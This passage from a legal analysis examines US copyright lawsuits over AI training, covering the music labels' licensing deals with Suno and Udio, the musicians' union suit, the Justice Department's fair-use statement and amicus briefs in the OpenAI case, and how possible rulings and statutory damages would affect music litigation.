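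The word "learnings" also makes it unclear whether the new model depends on Suno's earlier ones, which were built on recordings Suno had not licensed. Universal and Sony dispute Suno's account in their continuing litigation. A musicians' union alleges that the settlements let Suno and Udio keep developing technology they built from unlicensed recordings. If the new model depends on the earlier ones, it is weaker evidence that a developer could have started with licences alone.

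### Do settlements prove a market?

Settlements show that AI companies will pay, but they are poor evidence of what a training licence is worth. Sag argues to Judge Stein that licences bought to avoid litigation do not establish a broader market. The Supreme Court similarly held in *Rude v. Westcott*, an 1889 patent case, that money paid to settle an infringement claim could not serve as a measure of the invention's value.

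Universal and Sony list 60,202 recordings in their second suit against Suno. At the maximum of $150,000 in statutory damages for each, Suno would owe about $9 billion. A company that put its chance of such a loss at one in ten might still pay hundreds of millions of dollars to remove that risk. The payment would mostly reflect the cost of losing, so a judge could not tell from it what the company would pay for training data if nobody threatened to sue.

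The contracts with Suno and Udio also seem to combine a settlement with a licence. The American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) alleges that Universal and Warner received money for past infringement, licensed their catalogues for past and future training, and will earn more as the companies use the recordings. The union has not seen the contracts, but its allegations fit what the labels announced.

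Some of the money also pays for uses that would need permission even if all training were fair use. Udio's planned service will reportedly let fans remix songs and make new tracks in the style of artists who have agreed to take part. A remix contains part of the original recording, so Udio would need the label's consent to sell it. Brody said the aim of the Warner partnership was to build new products, and that it would be wrong to see it as "a desire to license the data for our models".

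KLAY, Stability AI, ElevenLabs and Musixmatch are more useful examples for the music groups because their deals did not end lawsuits with their licensors. But they all signed after the majors sued Suno and Udio in June 2024, so they may also have signed to avoid a similar suit. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) describes the licences as a way to turn AI music firms from lawsuit targets into paying customers.

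A market can be real even if buyers pay partly to avoid being sued. Spotify pays labels partly for that reason, and nobody doubts that there is a market for streaming rights. But everyone agrees that Spotify needs permission, while the need for permission to train AI is disputed. A judge can therefore fairly treat voluntary AI training deals as evidence that buyers and sellers can agree on terms, but not as proof that buyers had to pay.

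### OpenAI's agreements with news publishers

Music deals are only indirect evidence in a case about books and journalism. OpenAI's own agreements are more relevant, including those with the Associated Press (July 2023), Axel Springer (December 2023), Vox Media and The Atlantic (both May 2024) and Time (June 2024). Sag (2025) puts the value of such agreements between AI developers and content owners in the hundreds of millions of dollars in *The False Hope of Content Licensing at Internet Scale*.

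Sag argues that people misread many of these deals. Several mainly give a developer reliable access to material, or let a chatbot fetch current articles and use them in its answers. Reddit, for example, sells access to posts whose copyright belongs to its users, so it could not sue a developer for copying them. Sag is right that a payment for access is not necessarily a payment for copyright, but some agreements include training. When OpenAI announced its partnership with Axel Springer, it said the publisher's journalism would appear in ChatGPT's answers and also help train OpenAI's models.

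The most relevant deal for the New York Times is its own May 2025 agreement to license its editorial content to Amazon for uses that include training AI models. OpenAI can still argue that Amazon also paid for other uses or wanted to avoid a lawsuit, but it would be hard to argue that nobody would buy training rights from the Times.

Sag accepts that there is a plausible case for licensing retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches an article and then quotes or closely paraphrases it. If the news deals mainly cover retrieval, they support the publishers' case on retrieval more than their case on training.

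Book authors have less evidence of a licensing market. The Copyright Alliance tells Judge Stein that licensing markets are "robust" and cites, among other sources, Princeton University Press's August 2026 partnership with Cashmere on AI licensing. But a university press publishes few novels like those of George R.R. Martin or John Grisham. Evidence that developers have offered to license popular fiction would help the authors more, since licences for songs or newspaper archives are weak evidence of a market for such books.

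### Can a developer license everything it needs?

Fischer reports that OpenAI and other developers say a licensing system would be too cumbersome. Sag defends that view in the most detail, giving two reasons.

Sag argues first that a developer would spend more on finding and paying most owners than their work is worth, since a single blog post, for example, adds almost nothing to a model trained on trillions of tokens. In his view, licensing makes sense only with companies that control large collections, but those companies don't own enough text. By his estimate, the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3.

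That figure shows that newspapers can't supply all the text a model needs, but it can also help their case. If the 10.8 million articles in the OpenAI case average 1,000 tokens each, they total about 11 billion tokens, or less than 0.1% of Llama 3's training data. A developer could license that many articles, or leave them out, with little effect on the size of its training data. The music groups also want developers to leave out what they cannot license. They cite *Basic Books v. Kinko's* (1991), in which a judge in the same New York court rejected a copy shop's claim that requiring permission for course packs would halt education.

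Music is easier to license than the open web because a few companies control most of the popular songs and the industry already sells rights in bulk. ASCAP, for example, sells bars and radio stations a blanket licence to play everything in its repertoire, and divides the fees largely according to how often people play each song. In a post about the OpenAI case, Sag accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, citing ASCAP, but says it will not work for billions.

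This distinction makes his argument much weaker for Suno than for OpenAI. Suno could license a great deal of music from a few labels, publishers and distributors, while OpenAI wants text from millions of people who have never sold a licence.

A blanket licence for training would also lack the usage data that ASCAP can get from radio stations' reports of which songs they played. Sag says that nobody can reliably trace an AI output to the works that influenced it, so a collecting society for language models would have no usage to count. He expects such a society to pay large owners who already have deals and hardly anyone else, so the scheme would work more like a tax than a licence.

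His criticism is fair for a scheme that claims to pay for influence, but a society could use a cruder formula, such as paying owners by the number of their works a developer trained on or by how often people stream them. STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, has already devised a licence for AI training. These formulas would not measure what each song contributed, but the streaming royalties that the industry already accepts don't either, since a song earns the same for a play however much it matters to the listener.

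Infeasibility does not settle the fair use question, as Sag acknowledges, but it does affect how much harm a judge can find. The Copyright Office concluded in 2025 that available licences count against unlicensed copying, but that the fourth factor may favour fair use for works that developers cannot practically license. If Judge Stein agreed, the Times could have a stronger claim than a blogger whose work OpenAI copied in the same way. That result follows from *Texaco*, but it gives the most protection to owners who already have the power to sell licences.

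### Who receives the money

Universal said that its Udio settlement and the new licences would compensate its artists, according to Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025). Universal also lets them choose whether AI companies can train on their music, according to Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026). Session musicians have less control because they usually play for a fee and own no copyright in the recording.

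Congress set the split of digital radio royalties by statute. Under the compulsory licence, half goes to the owner of the recording, 45% to the featured artists and 5% to session musicians and backing singers. No similar rule covers AI licences, so the split depends on contracts.

The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) sued Universal and Warner over those contracts in New York on 5 June 2026. The union says the labels licensed thousands of its members' recordings to Suno and Udio without paying the players or naming the recordings. Sony, which has settled with neither AI company, is not a defendant. The union points out that in 2024 the same labels accused Suno and Udio of diluting "the royalty pools paid out to artists".

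The suit depends on Article 21(a) of the union's agreement with the labels. When a label uses a recording for a purpose the agreement does not cover, it must notify the union and pay the musicians what they would have earned if they had recorded it for that purpose. For example, if an album track later appears in a film, the musicians who played on it would get what the union's film agreement provides. The union argues that AI training is such a purpose.

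Universal replies that the clause only converts payments to a rate in another union agreement, and no agreement sets a rate for AI training. Warner accuses the union of trying to place "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*. The union has the better reading of "a purpose not covered", since musicians in 1975 weren't recording to train AI models. Universal has a serious point about the amount, because a court would have no obvious rate to copy. The union's demand for a list of the recordings looks easier to grant, since a judge could order the list without setting a rate.

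On 21 July Judge Edgardo Ramos allowed the union to amend its complaint, and it filed the new version three days later. The labels moved to dismiss it in August, and the union opposed the motions in September. *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026) reports that the judge was considering the motions in mid-September. No ruling had appeared by early December.

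Houghton's claim that the labels keep all the proceeds goes further than the evidence. The union's complaint concerns the musicians it represents, and Universal's spokesperson told PYMNTS that the company's licences ensure compensation for artists and songwriters. The spokesperson also said Universal would resolve the union's concerns in contract talks, which were due to restart in November. The union is asking for the right to refuse AI training as well as for credit and payment, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *‘Human Made, Human Paid’* (2026).

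The fourth factor concerns the market for the copyrighted work, so how the labels divide the money does not change it. That division does matter to the music groups' claim that copyright rewards the humans who make music. In October the union joined SAG-AFTRA and both Writers Guilds in a brief supporting the plaintiffs against OpenAI, so it is not arguing for free training.

If Judge Ramos lets the suit continue, the labels may have to hand over their contracts with Suno and Udio. The contracts could show how much of the payments covered past copying and how much covered future training, although the court might keep the figures sealed.

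## What did the US government and the other outside parties tell the court?

The US Justice Department argued to Judge Stein that training language models on copyrighted text is fair use. He accepted 56 amicus briefs, and most of the other outside parties that took a side in them argued that it is not.

### The Justice Department's statement

The department filed a statement of interest, the government's equivalent of an amicus brief. A federal statute (28 U.S.C. § 517) lets it send lawyers to represent the interests of the United States in a lawsuit between other parties. The law firm Sterne Kessler (2026) notes that the department, unlike an ordinary amicus, doesn't need the judge's permission to file. According to Lowenstein Sandler, this appears to be the federal government's first direct involvement in a case about AI training.

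The Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) and the court's filing stamp are both dated 1 September 2026. Albanese gives 4 September, but that was the day the Authors Guild (2026) and its co-plaintiffs filed their summary judgment motion. The department therefore wrote before the two sides had set out their evidence.

The department says that developers copy an article to build "an intelligent, interactive model", while a newspaper publishes it to inform or entertain readers. OpenAI prefers this broad description of purpose. Like OpenAI, the department compares training with the copying of Java code that the Supreme Court excused in *Google v. Oracle*. It gives little weight to OpenAI's profits. It also sees no great problem with copying whole works, because training alone doesn't show the public any of the text.

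The department rejects dilution as a form of market harm and counts only outputs that are substantially similar to the original. It cites the writer Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department says that if training and output were a single use, Didion would have been liable to Hemingway every time she published. It also wants the judge to count the public benefits of AI under the fourth factor, as the Supreme Court did for Google's software.

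The government also says that American security agencies need good AI models, and that a licensing requirement would help competitors in countries that don't consistently respect US copyright. It adds that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, which would act as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies".

Some AI start-ups evidently disagree. PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026) reports that they filed on the side of the authors and publishers. A start-up that pays for its training data is at a disadvantage if a bigger rival can take the same material for free. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns for competition, also told the judge that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem, according to Kang.

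### What the department left open

The department limits its conclusion to training and says that courts can assess outputs case by case. It accepts that an output may not be transformative if the model reconstructs a copyrighted work for a user. A music publisher could therefore agree with the whole statement and still sue over a lyric that ChatGPT displayed in full.

But the department does take a side on outputs in general. It says new works cannot cause the relevant kind of market harm unless they closely resemble the originals. It also argues that a "tiny sliver" of copied outputs would not justify a remedy that threatened language models as a whole.

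The statement doesn't mention pirated books, so it doesn't directly help OpenAI with the claim over its LibGen downloads. It doesn't analyse retrieval either. It concerns written works, and the department calls training transformative partly because a language model can edit an email or translate a passage, which a song generator such as Suno can't do.

Sag agrees with most of the statement but thinks it separates training from outputs too strictly. He imagines a developer that trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and releases a product that reliably writes new Harry Potter stories, closely copying J.K. Rowling's characters and plots. He says it would be artificial to ignore those stories when deciding why the developer copied the books. His example is extreme, but it shows that the judge can treat training and output as separate uses and still use evidence about one to understand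 the other. The judge could therefore still consider the music groups' argument about purpose, which relies on outputs.

### Would a ruling against OpenAI hold back science?

The department argues that a ruling against fair use would "severely hamper" progress in science and the arts. As evidence, it cites OpenAI's announcement that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, and an Anthropic post about protein design. It adds that New York Times journalists use language models to plan and edit articles.

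These examples show that language models are useful to scientists and writers, which the plaintiffs have little reason to deny, but not that the models would have been worse or arrived much later if developers had paid for newspaper articles and novels. To support the word "severely", the department would need to estimate how much licences would cost and how much they would slow development. It offers no such estimate, and in a footnote it takes no position on whether licensing is financially or logistically feasible.

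Vivek Shah, chief executive of the news plaintiff Ziff Davis, has called the government's argument muddled, according to Fischer and Flynn (2026) in *Scoop*. But the department's two positions are compatible, since a fee can slow an industry down without being impossible to pay. In the same footnote, the department makes the more modest claim that paid licensing would "at least hamper innovation". This is plausible, but almost any cost hampers innovation, including the cost of chips and electricity.

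### The news publishers' reply

The news plaintiffs answered on 28 September with a 21-page response, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) summarises. They say that the statement deserves "no weight at all", for these reasons:

- It came a few days too early to draw on the evidence that both sides filed with their motions.
- It ignores the Copyright Office's 2025 analysis, and in particular what the Office said about works taken from pirate sites.
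- It departs from the White House's own March 2026 framework, which encouraged licensing.
- Licences already exist, and their cost is small compared with what AI developers spend.

The book authors did not join this response.

The objection about evidence is strong. The department relied on earlier rulings, the Times's complaint and OpenAI's account of its safeguards. Its remark about a tiny sliver of copied outputs turned out to fit the evidence on word-for-word copying, since both sides' experts found very few copied passages in real conversations. But the department could not consider what OpenAI's employees had said about why they wanted good writing, which is relevant to the purpose of the copying.

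The publishers are only partly right about the Copyright Office. In a footnote, the department calls the reasoning on market dilution in the Office's report "threadbare" and says the judge owes it no deference. The department doesn't respond to what the Office said about piracy.

The objection about the White House framework is weaker, because a government can want more licensing without believing that the law requires it. According to the department, the framework encouraged Congress to consider ways to make licensing easier, but also stated that training on copyrighted material does not in itself violate copyright law.

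### How much weight does the statement deserve?

Judge Stein has to give weight to the department's reasoning only as far as it persuades him. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, even when a government agency administers it. The department cites that decision against the Copyright Office, but it applies equally to the department, which does not administer the Copyright Act. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), judges can still give some weight to a government view if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent with the government's earlier positions.

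The statement's weak point is that the Copyright Office had taken a different view of market harm. Bloomberg Law's *Authors Point to Copyright Office AI Analysis to Bolster Suits* (2025) reports that the Office released its analysis between President Trump's dismissals of two executives at the Library of Congress. One of them, Shira Perlmutter, ran the Copyright Office and is challenging her removal in court. Fischer and Flynn report that the department's statement surprised both the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office. The judge therefore has two conflicting government opinions, neither of which binds him.

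Even people who agree with the department have reservations. *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, on the technology site Techdirt, supports the department's reading of fair use but says in its headline that the department has no credibility. Sag calls the filing a huge victory for OpenAI, though he says the judge is free to ignore it. He would be surprised if a court cited national security as its reason for reading the fair use statute one way, but not if such concerns influenced a judge without being stated. That seems fair. A judge who already thinks training is transformative can cite the government for support, but the statement offers other judges few legal arguments that OpenAI has not made itself.

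### Counting the briefs

Albanese counted 52 amicus briefs by the deadline of 30 October: 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and 8 neutral. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that filed for the defendants, later counted 56: 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 neutral. Kang cites the later count and thinks 56 is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court.

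Both sides have presented the numbers to their own advantage. Harfield (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance when there were 52 briefs, wrote in a headline that a "majority" supported the copyright owners. Albanese counted exactly half, though later figures give the plaintiffs a narrow majority. On 30 October, OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs in favour of fair use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, points out that the company did not mention any of the briefs against it.

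Timing explains why the total rose from 52 to 56. The division by side also depends on whether one goes by what a filer declared or by what it argued, as these examples show:

| Filer | Declared position | Argument | How others treated it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency | Advocates no outcome | Training licences are workable | Fischer counts it as support for the Times |
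| Matthew Sag | Supports neither party | Training on books is generally fair use | OpenAI quotes him among its 20 supporters |
| Wikimedia Foundation | Supports neither party | Training was probably fair use, but fetching webpages and reproducing them in answers probably is not | OpenAI left it out of its list |

Hendrix observes that the Human Consent Foundation's argument favours the plaintiffs, whatever its stated position. Sag's argument similarly favours OpenAI on training. If the count of 56 treats both as neutral, moving each to the side it favours would make it 30 for the plaintiffs, 20 for the defendants and 6 neutral. Wikimedia agrees with OpenAI about training and with the publishers about much of retrieval, so it doesn't belong on either side. A count by side doesn't show this distinction between training and retrieval, although Judge Stein may well draw it.

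### Musicians, unions and the owners of their work

Most of the music world's briefs favour the plaintiffs. Organisations representing record labels and publishers filed briefs, and several performers put their names to one from the Human Consent Foundation. Fischer lists Madonna, Bette Midler and the actor Anne Hathaway among that brief's supporters, and Hendrix adds the musician Nick Hexum, the actor Cate Blanchett and the director Steven Soderbergh.

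The American Federation of Musicians filed jointly with the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the eastern and western branches of the Writers Guild of America. The unions say they are defending more than 250,000 entertainment and media workers. *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case* (Phillips, 2026) quotes their objection that AI companies are "appropriating the work of middle- and working-class people to develop their technology". They told the judge that unlicensed training harms the professionals who make the work as well as the companies that own it.

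The musician Trevor Lawrence Jr. took the other side, in a joint brief with the Chamber of Progress and the Abundance Institute, a think tank. The newsletter Disconnect describes the Chamber as a lobby group that represents Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, among others, and has campaigned on the idea that generative AI lowers the barriers to making art. OpenAI also quotes the composer Michael Wall. The two men's support shows that musicians don't all agree, but neither it nor the famous names on the Human Consent Foundation's brief can establish how common each view is.

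Unions and copyright owners both want the court to find that AI training is not fair use, because nobody will pay for training if it is free. They disagree about who controls the licence and who receives the money. The musicians' union supports the labels' position in the OpenAI case but is suing Universal and Warner over this disagreement.

Screenwriters have a similar problem. Film studios usually own the copyright in the scripts they commission, so writers generally can't sue an AI company for copying them and must rely on the studio to act. Henerson (2026), in the Writers Guild's magazine, reports that the Guild urged the studios to "come off the sidelines". When Disney instead announced an agreement with OpenAI, the Guild said the deal "appears to sanction its theft of our work", according to Laughing Place's *Disney and OpenAI*. Copyright owners say AI companies should license their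 work, as OpenAI did with Disney, but the writers had not agreed to the deal.

This is why unions trust contracts more than copyright. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the head of SAG-AFTRA, said in March 2026 that collective bargaining had been "the fastest and most effective way" to regulate AI (Fortune, 2026).

### Who supports OpenAI, and why

Technology companies have the most direct interest in a ruling for OpenAI. Midjourney and Runway, which make image and video generators, filed together. Copyright owners have sued both companies. Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, also filed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body, told Judge Stein that training is "among the most clearly transformative uses a court has been asked to evaluate", because developers analyse the works instead of distributing them.

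In the music publishers' case against Anthropic, CCIA (2026) and two other technology groups had argued that the purpose of copyright is to promote "Progress—Not Protectionism". They treat payment for training as protection for existing businesses against new ones. The copyright owners reply that they are asking to be paid for copying, which is an ordinary use of copyright. The slogan doesn't help the judge decide, because whether asking for payment is protectionism depends on whether the copying needed permission.

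The American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries filed with the American Council of the Blind and two technology trade groups. The libraries' reasons are different because they depend on fair use to scan whole books for search and for blind readers. The Second Circuit approved both practices in its 2014 *HathiTrust* decision. A ruling that copying whole books is not fair use whenever somebody could sell a licence might threaten this work, even though libraries don't compete with authors. Judge Stein could avoid this and leave *HathiTrust* intact by relying on OpenAI's commercial purpose and the text its products generate.

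The Authors Alliance wants fair use to keep protecting research and creative reuse, because authors build on earlier work. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge, another digital rights group, also support OpenAI. They worry mainly about a precedent that would apply to people with far less money than OpenAI.

The outside parties did not all take the side their profession would suggest. OpenAI quotes a brief by the law professor Brian Frye and the Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist Ron Suskind, while Jim Albrecht, a former Google news executive, joined a brief for the plaintiffs.

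### Can 56 briefs sway one judge?

Most research on amicus briefs concerns the Supreme Court rather than trial courts, where such briefs are much less common. In a 2000 study of about 50 years of Supreme Court cases, the law professors Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill found that a side with one or two briefs tended to do slightly better than an opponent with none, but that a larger lead did not help further. The plaintiffs' lead of ten briefs in the OpenAI case is therefore unlikely to matter much in itself.

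Kearney and Merrill also found that the federal government did well when it filed as a friend of the court, perhaps partly because its lawyers choose their cases carefully. Their finding was about the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court and deals with the justices regularly. The statement in the OpenAI case came from the Associate Attorney General's office, so it may not carry the same authority with Judge Stein.

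Outside briefs are also less useful to a trial judge than to an appeals court, because much of a trial judge's work is deciding what the evidence shows, and outside parties cannot add evidence. The briefs can still help with questions of law. The Justice Department complains that Judge Chhabria developed his theory of market dilution without proper briefing. Judge Stein, by contrast, has dozens of briefs on the subject, from people who disagree about nearly every part of it. But the parties had only a week between the deadline for outside briefs and their final replies, so they had little time to answer any new arguments in them.

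## What would a ruling in the OpenAI case change for music?

Judge Stein's ruling won't decide any of the music industry's lawsuits, because no record label or music publisher is a party to the case. It will bind OpenAI, Microsoft, and the authors and publishers suing them. Judges in the music cases may still find his reasoning persuasive, and AI companies and music companies will take it into account when they negotiate licences. If the Second Circuit reviewed the ruling on appeal, the New York judges hearing Sony's lawsuits against Udio would have to follow that court's decision.

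### Which judges would have to follow it?

A US trial judge doesn't have to follow another trial judge's ruling, even one from the same courthouse. Judges Alsup and Chhabria could therefore reach different views, which Fenwick's *Two federal courts rule that reproduction of books to train LLMs* compares. An appeals court's decision binds every federal trial court in its region, or circuit. Courts elsewhere may consider it but don't have to follow it.

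| Lawsuits | Where | Appeals court | Would a Second Circuit decision bind the judge? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The OpenAI case | New York | Second Circuit | Yes |
| Sony v. Udio (two suits) | New York | Second Circuit | Yes |
| Universal and Sony v. Suno (two suits) | Massachusetts | First Circuit | No |
| Music publishers v. Anthropic | California | Ninth Circuit | No |

Sony has sued Udio twice (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). According to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*, Sony filed the second suit after failing to expand the first, and it accuses Udio of copying thousands of recordings.

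ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) shows two smaller cases in Illinois, one against Suno and one against Udio, which fall under the Seventh Circuit. The site also lists a smaller suit against Suno before Judge Castel in New York, so Suno has some direct exposure to the Second Circuit too.

Even a binding decision would leave Judge Hellerstein some discretion in the Udio case. If the Second Circuit held that training ChatGPT was fair because people use it for so many things, Sony would answer that Udio only makes music. If the court held that OpenAI's purpose was too close to a novelist's, Udio would struggle to show that a song generator's purpose is any further from a musician's. So a ruling against OpenAI on that ground would hurt Udio more than an OpenAI win would help it. A ruling against OpenAI based on its use of pirated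 books would give Judge Hellerstein much less guidance.

OpenAI also has more to lose than its opponents in later lawsuits. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court let judges hold a defendant to findings made against it in an earlier case, even when a new plaintiff sues. A music publisher suing OpenAI over lyrics could try to use a finding about why OpenAI copied text. But if OpenAI wins the current case, it can't hold that publisher to the result, because the publisher never had a chance to argue the case.

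### How much money is at stake?

A copyright owner who wins can ask for statutory damages instead of proving its losses. Section 504 of the copyright statute sets them between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. These are the totals for four of the music suits if the plaintiffs won on every work:

| Suit | Works | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
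| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishers v. Anthropic, 2023 | 499 | $374,250 | $15.0 million | $74.9 million |
| Publishers v. Anthropic, January 2026 | 20,517 | $15.4 million | $615.5 million | $3.08 billion |
| Labels v. Suno, 2024 | 560 | $420,000 | $16.8 million | $84.0 million |
| Labels v. Suno, September 2026 | 60,202 | $45.2 million | $1.81 billion | $9.03 billion |

These figures are bounds rather than forecasts. Suno would owe nothing for infringement if its fair use defence succeeded. If the defence failed, the labels would still have to prove that they own each recording and, in general, that they registered it before the infringement began.

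The number of works could also shrink, because the statute counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. In 2010 the Second Circuit allowed only one award per album for music that the owners had issued as albums. If that rule applied to all 60,202 recordings and they came from twelve-track albums, the maximum would fall from $9.03 billion to about $750 million. But in 2016 the same court allowed separate awards for songs that the owners also sold individually, as labels now do with most tracks. The First Circuit, which covers Suno's Massachusetts cases, asks whether each item has its own economic value. That test probably favours the labels.

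A jury then chooses a figure within the range. A Massachusetts jury awarded $22,500 for each of 30 songs in a file-sharing case against a student, Joel Tenenbaum, and the First Circuit upheld the award in 2013. At that rate, damages in the second Suno suit would total $1.35 billion, although jurors might well choose a smaller amount per recording because the suit covers 60,202 of them. If each recording brought the roughly $3,100 that Anthropic paid per book in its settlement, the total would be about $187 million.

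The highest damages require proof that the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk, so the plaintiffs in the OpenAI case want the company's messages with its lawyers about deleting pirated data. At a hearing in January 2026, Judge Stein said the messages might be privileged, but called OpenAI's wavering over its explanation "not a good look". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026) reported that proof of knowing infringement could expose OpenAI to billions of dollars in damages. Suno's internal messages about downloading from YouTube could matter in the same way.

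### If training is fair use

Anthropic would gain the most from a ruling that training is fair use, because the suits against it most resemble the OpenAI case. Judge Lee could still disagree with Judge Stein, and she may rule before he does. If she also found training to be fair use, the publishers could still pursue their claims about torrented songbooks and lyrics in Claude's outputs, but they would lose the training claim, which covers every lyric on their lists.

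Suno and Udio would also cite the ruling, though it would fit song generators less well. It could help Suno even if Suno later lost on fair use. A company can defend itself against a charge of wilful infringement by arguing that it reasonably believed its copying was lawful, and a federal judge's approval of similar copying makes that belief look more reasonable. Without wilfulness, the maximum damages in the second suit are $1.81 billion. The labels could point out that Suno started copying before any court had approved training.

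A ruling for OpenAI would probably make licences cheaper, because developers buy them partly to avoid the risk of losing in court. Suppose a developer expects to pay $187 million if it loses. At a 50% chance of losing, avoiding that risk is worth about $94 million. If the ruling lowers the developer's estimate to 20%, avoiding it is worth about $37 million. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) calls such a ruling a potential "massive blow" to publishers' ability to control and charge for their work.

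The price of a license would not fall to zero, especially for music. A developer would still need permission to sell remixes of existing recordings, and it might pay for clean audio files, separate vocal and instrument tracks, or an artist's cooperation. A ruling wouldn't cancel existing contracts unless their terms provide for it, so labels would feel most of the pressure when those contracts come up for renewal.

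### If training is fair but some copies are not

Judge Stein could find training lawful and still rule against OpenAI's downloads from LibGen, Microsoft's retrieval of articles or some of its chatbot's outputs. A split ruling seems at least as plausible as a complete win for either side, since Judge Alsup split the *Bartz* case similarly.

Such a ruling would help music publishers more than labels. A decision against the LibGen downloads would support the publishers' suit against Anthropic over 20,517 works, because they say the company torrented songbooks from the same library. A decision against word-for-word outputs would help them with any lyrics that Claude recited. But damages for outputs would cover only the songs that the publishers could show Claude had reproduced, while a training claim covers a whole catalogue.

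The labels would have to rely more on their claim that Suno got around YouTube's technical protection. Section 1203 sets separate statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If a court counted one act for each of the 60,202 recordings, Suno would owe between $12 million and $151 million, which is a lot for a start-up but far less than $9 billion. Udio faces the same kind of claim.

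The effect on prices would depend on what counts as lawful access. Under Alsup's ruling, Anthropic could buy a printed book, scan it and train on the scan. If the same applied to music, a developer could buy all 60,202 recordings as downloads at $1.29 each for about $78,000. No court has held this, and download stores generally limit buyers to personal use, so the developer might face a claim for breach of contract. Still, a label would find it hard to charge millions for training if a developer could lawfully buy the files for thousands. Licences to display lyrics could become more valuable if the judge also ruled against retrieval, because a chatbot that fetches a lyric and shows it to a user would more closely resemble the conduct he had ruled against.

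### If training is not fair use

How much this outcome helped music would depend on Judge Stein's reasons. If he accepted the music groups' account of purpose, the labels could argue that it applies even more clearly to a song generator. If he relied on lost licence fees, both labels and publishers could point to their agreements with AI companies. The dilution argument would be less certain to apply to music, because the music companies would still need evidence of lost plays or sales. If he relied mainly on OpenAI's use of pirated books, the ruling would help the publishers suing over torrenting more than the labels suing over YouTube downloads.

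The judge might also rule for the authors but not for the newspapers. That would help songwriters more than the reverse, because lyrics are closer to fiction than to news.

Axios suggests that a ruling for the Times could "wreak havoc" on AI companies' business models, but a court wouldn't necessarily order anyone to shut down a model. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a Supreme Court patent decision that courts also apply to copyright, an owner who wants an injunction must show that money can't make up for the harm. The music companies' licensing deals help to show that unpaid training deprives owners of income, but they would weaken the case for an injunction because they also suggest that payment could compensate the owners.

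Licence prices would rise, since developers would expect to lose more often in court. But developers could train on other music instead, which would limit the increase. Suno says it built its newest model on licensed recordings and user data. If that works well, a developer may be able to do without the catalogue of a label that asks too much. The labels with the biggest hits would have the most bargaining power. An independent musician whose songs are easy to replace might get a small fee or no offer.

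### If the facts need a trial

Judge Stein could decide that a jury must settle some of the facts, such as whether OpenAI's models reduced book sales or why the company wanted particular books. That would leave the main question open, but he might still decide points of law. If he held that dilution counts as market harm and left only the amount for trial, labels and publishers would cite that holding immediately.

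A jury's verdict sets no precedent, and the judge would still make the final decision on fair use, so music lawyers would be waiting for Judge Stein's opinion after the trial. He might not hold all of the trials, because a case transferred into a multidistrict litigation normally returns to its original court for trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's map shows that Ziff Davis sued OpenAI in Delaware. An appeal from a trial there would go to the Third Circuit, which has already rejected the fair use defence of another AI company, Ross.

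Waiting for a trial would also increase the pressure to settle. Rijo notes that the news plaintiffs want damages for each article. If a court counted all 10.8 million articles separately, even the $750 minimum would come to $8.1 billion, though the compilation rule might reduce that substantially. A settlement could end OpenAI's risk without producing a ruling on training, as Anthropic's settlement did in part. Music companies could then cite another large payment in negotiations, but they would have no new ruling to support their claims.

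In the meantime, the lyrics case and the Suno case would continue on their own schedules. Companies would keep pricing licences while the law remained uncertain, which suits developers that can wait and owners that have already signed deals.

### How long would an appeal take?

The losing side usually has to wait until the trial court finishes the whole case to appeal. But in *Gelboim v. Bank of America* (2015), the Supreme Court held that if a judge completely ends one of the cases combined in multidistrict litigation, the loser can appeal at once, even though the others continue. A ruling on training alone might not allow an immediate appeal, because claims about downloads or outputs could remain. OpenAI could appeal immediately if Judge Stein issued an injunction against it.

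The parties can ask for an early appeal, before final judgment, under 28 U.S.C. § 1292(b). The trial judge must certify that the ruling involves a controlling question of law on which there is substantial ground for disagreement, and that an immediate appeal may end the case sooner. The appeals court then decides whether to hear the appeal.

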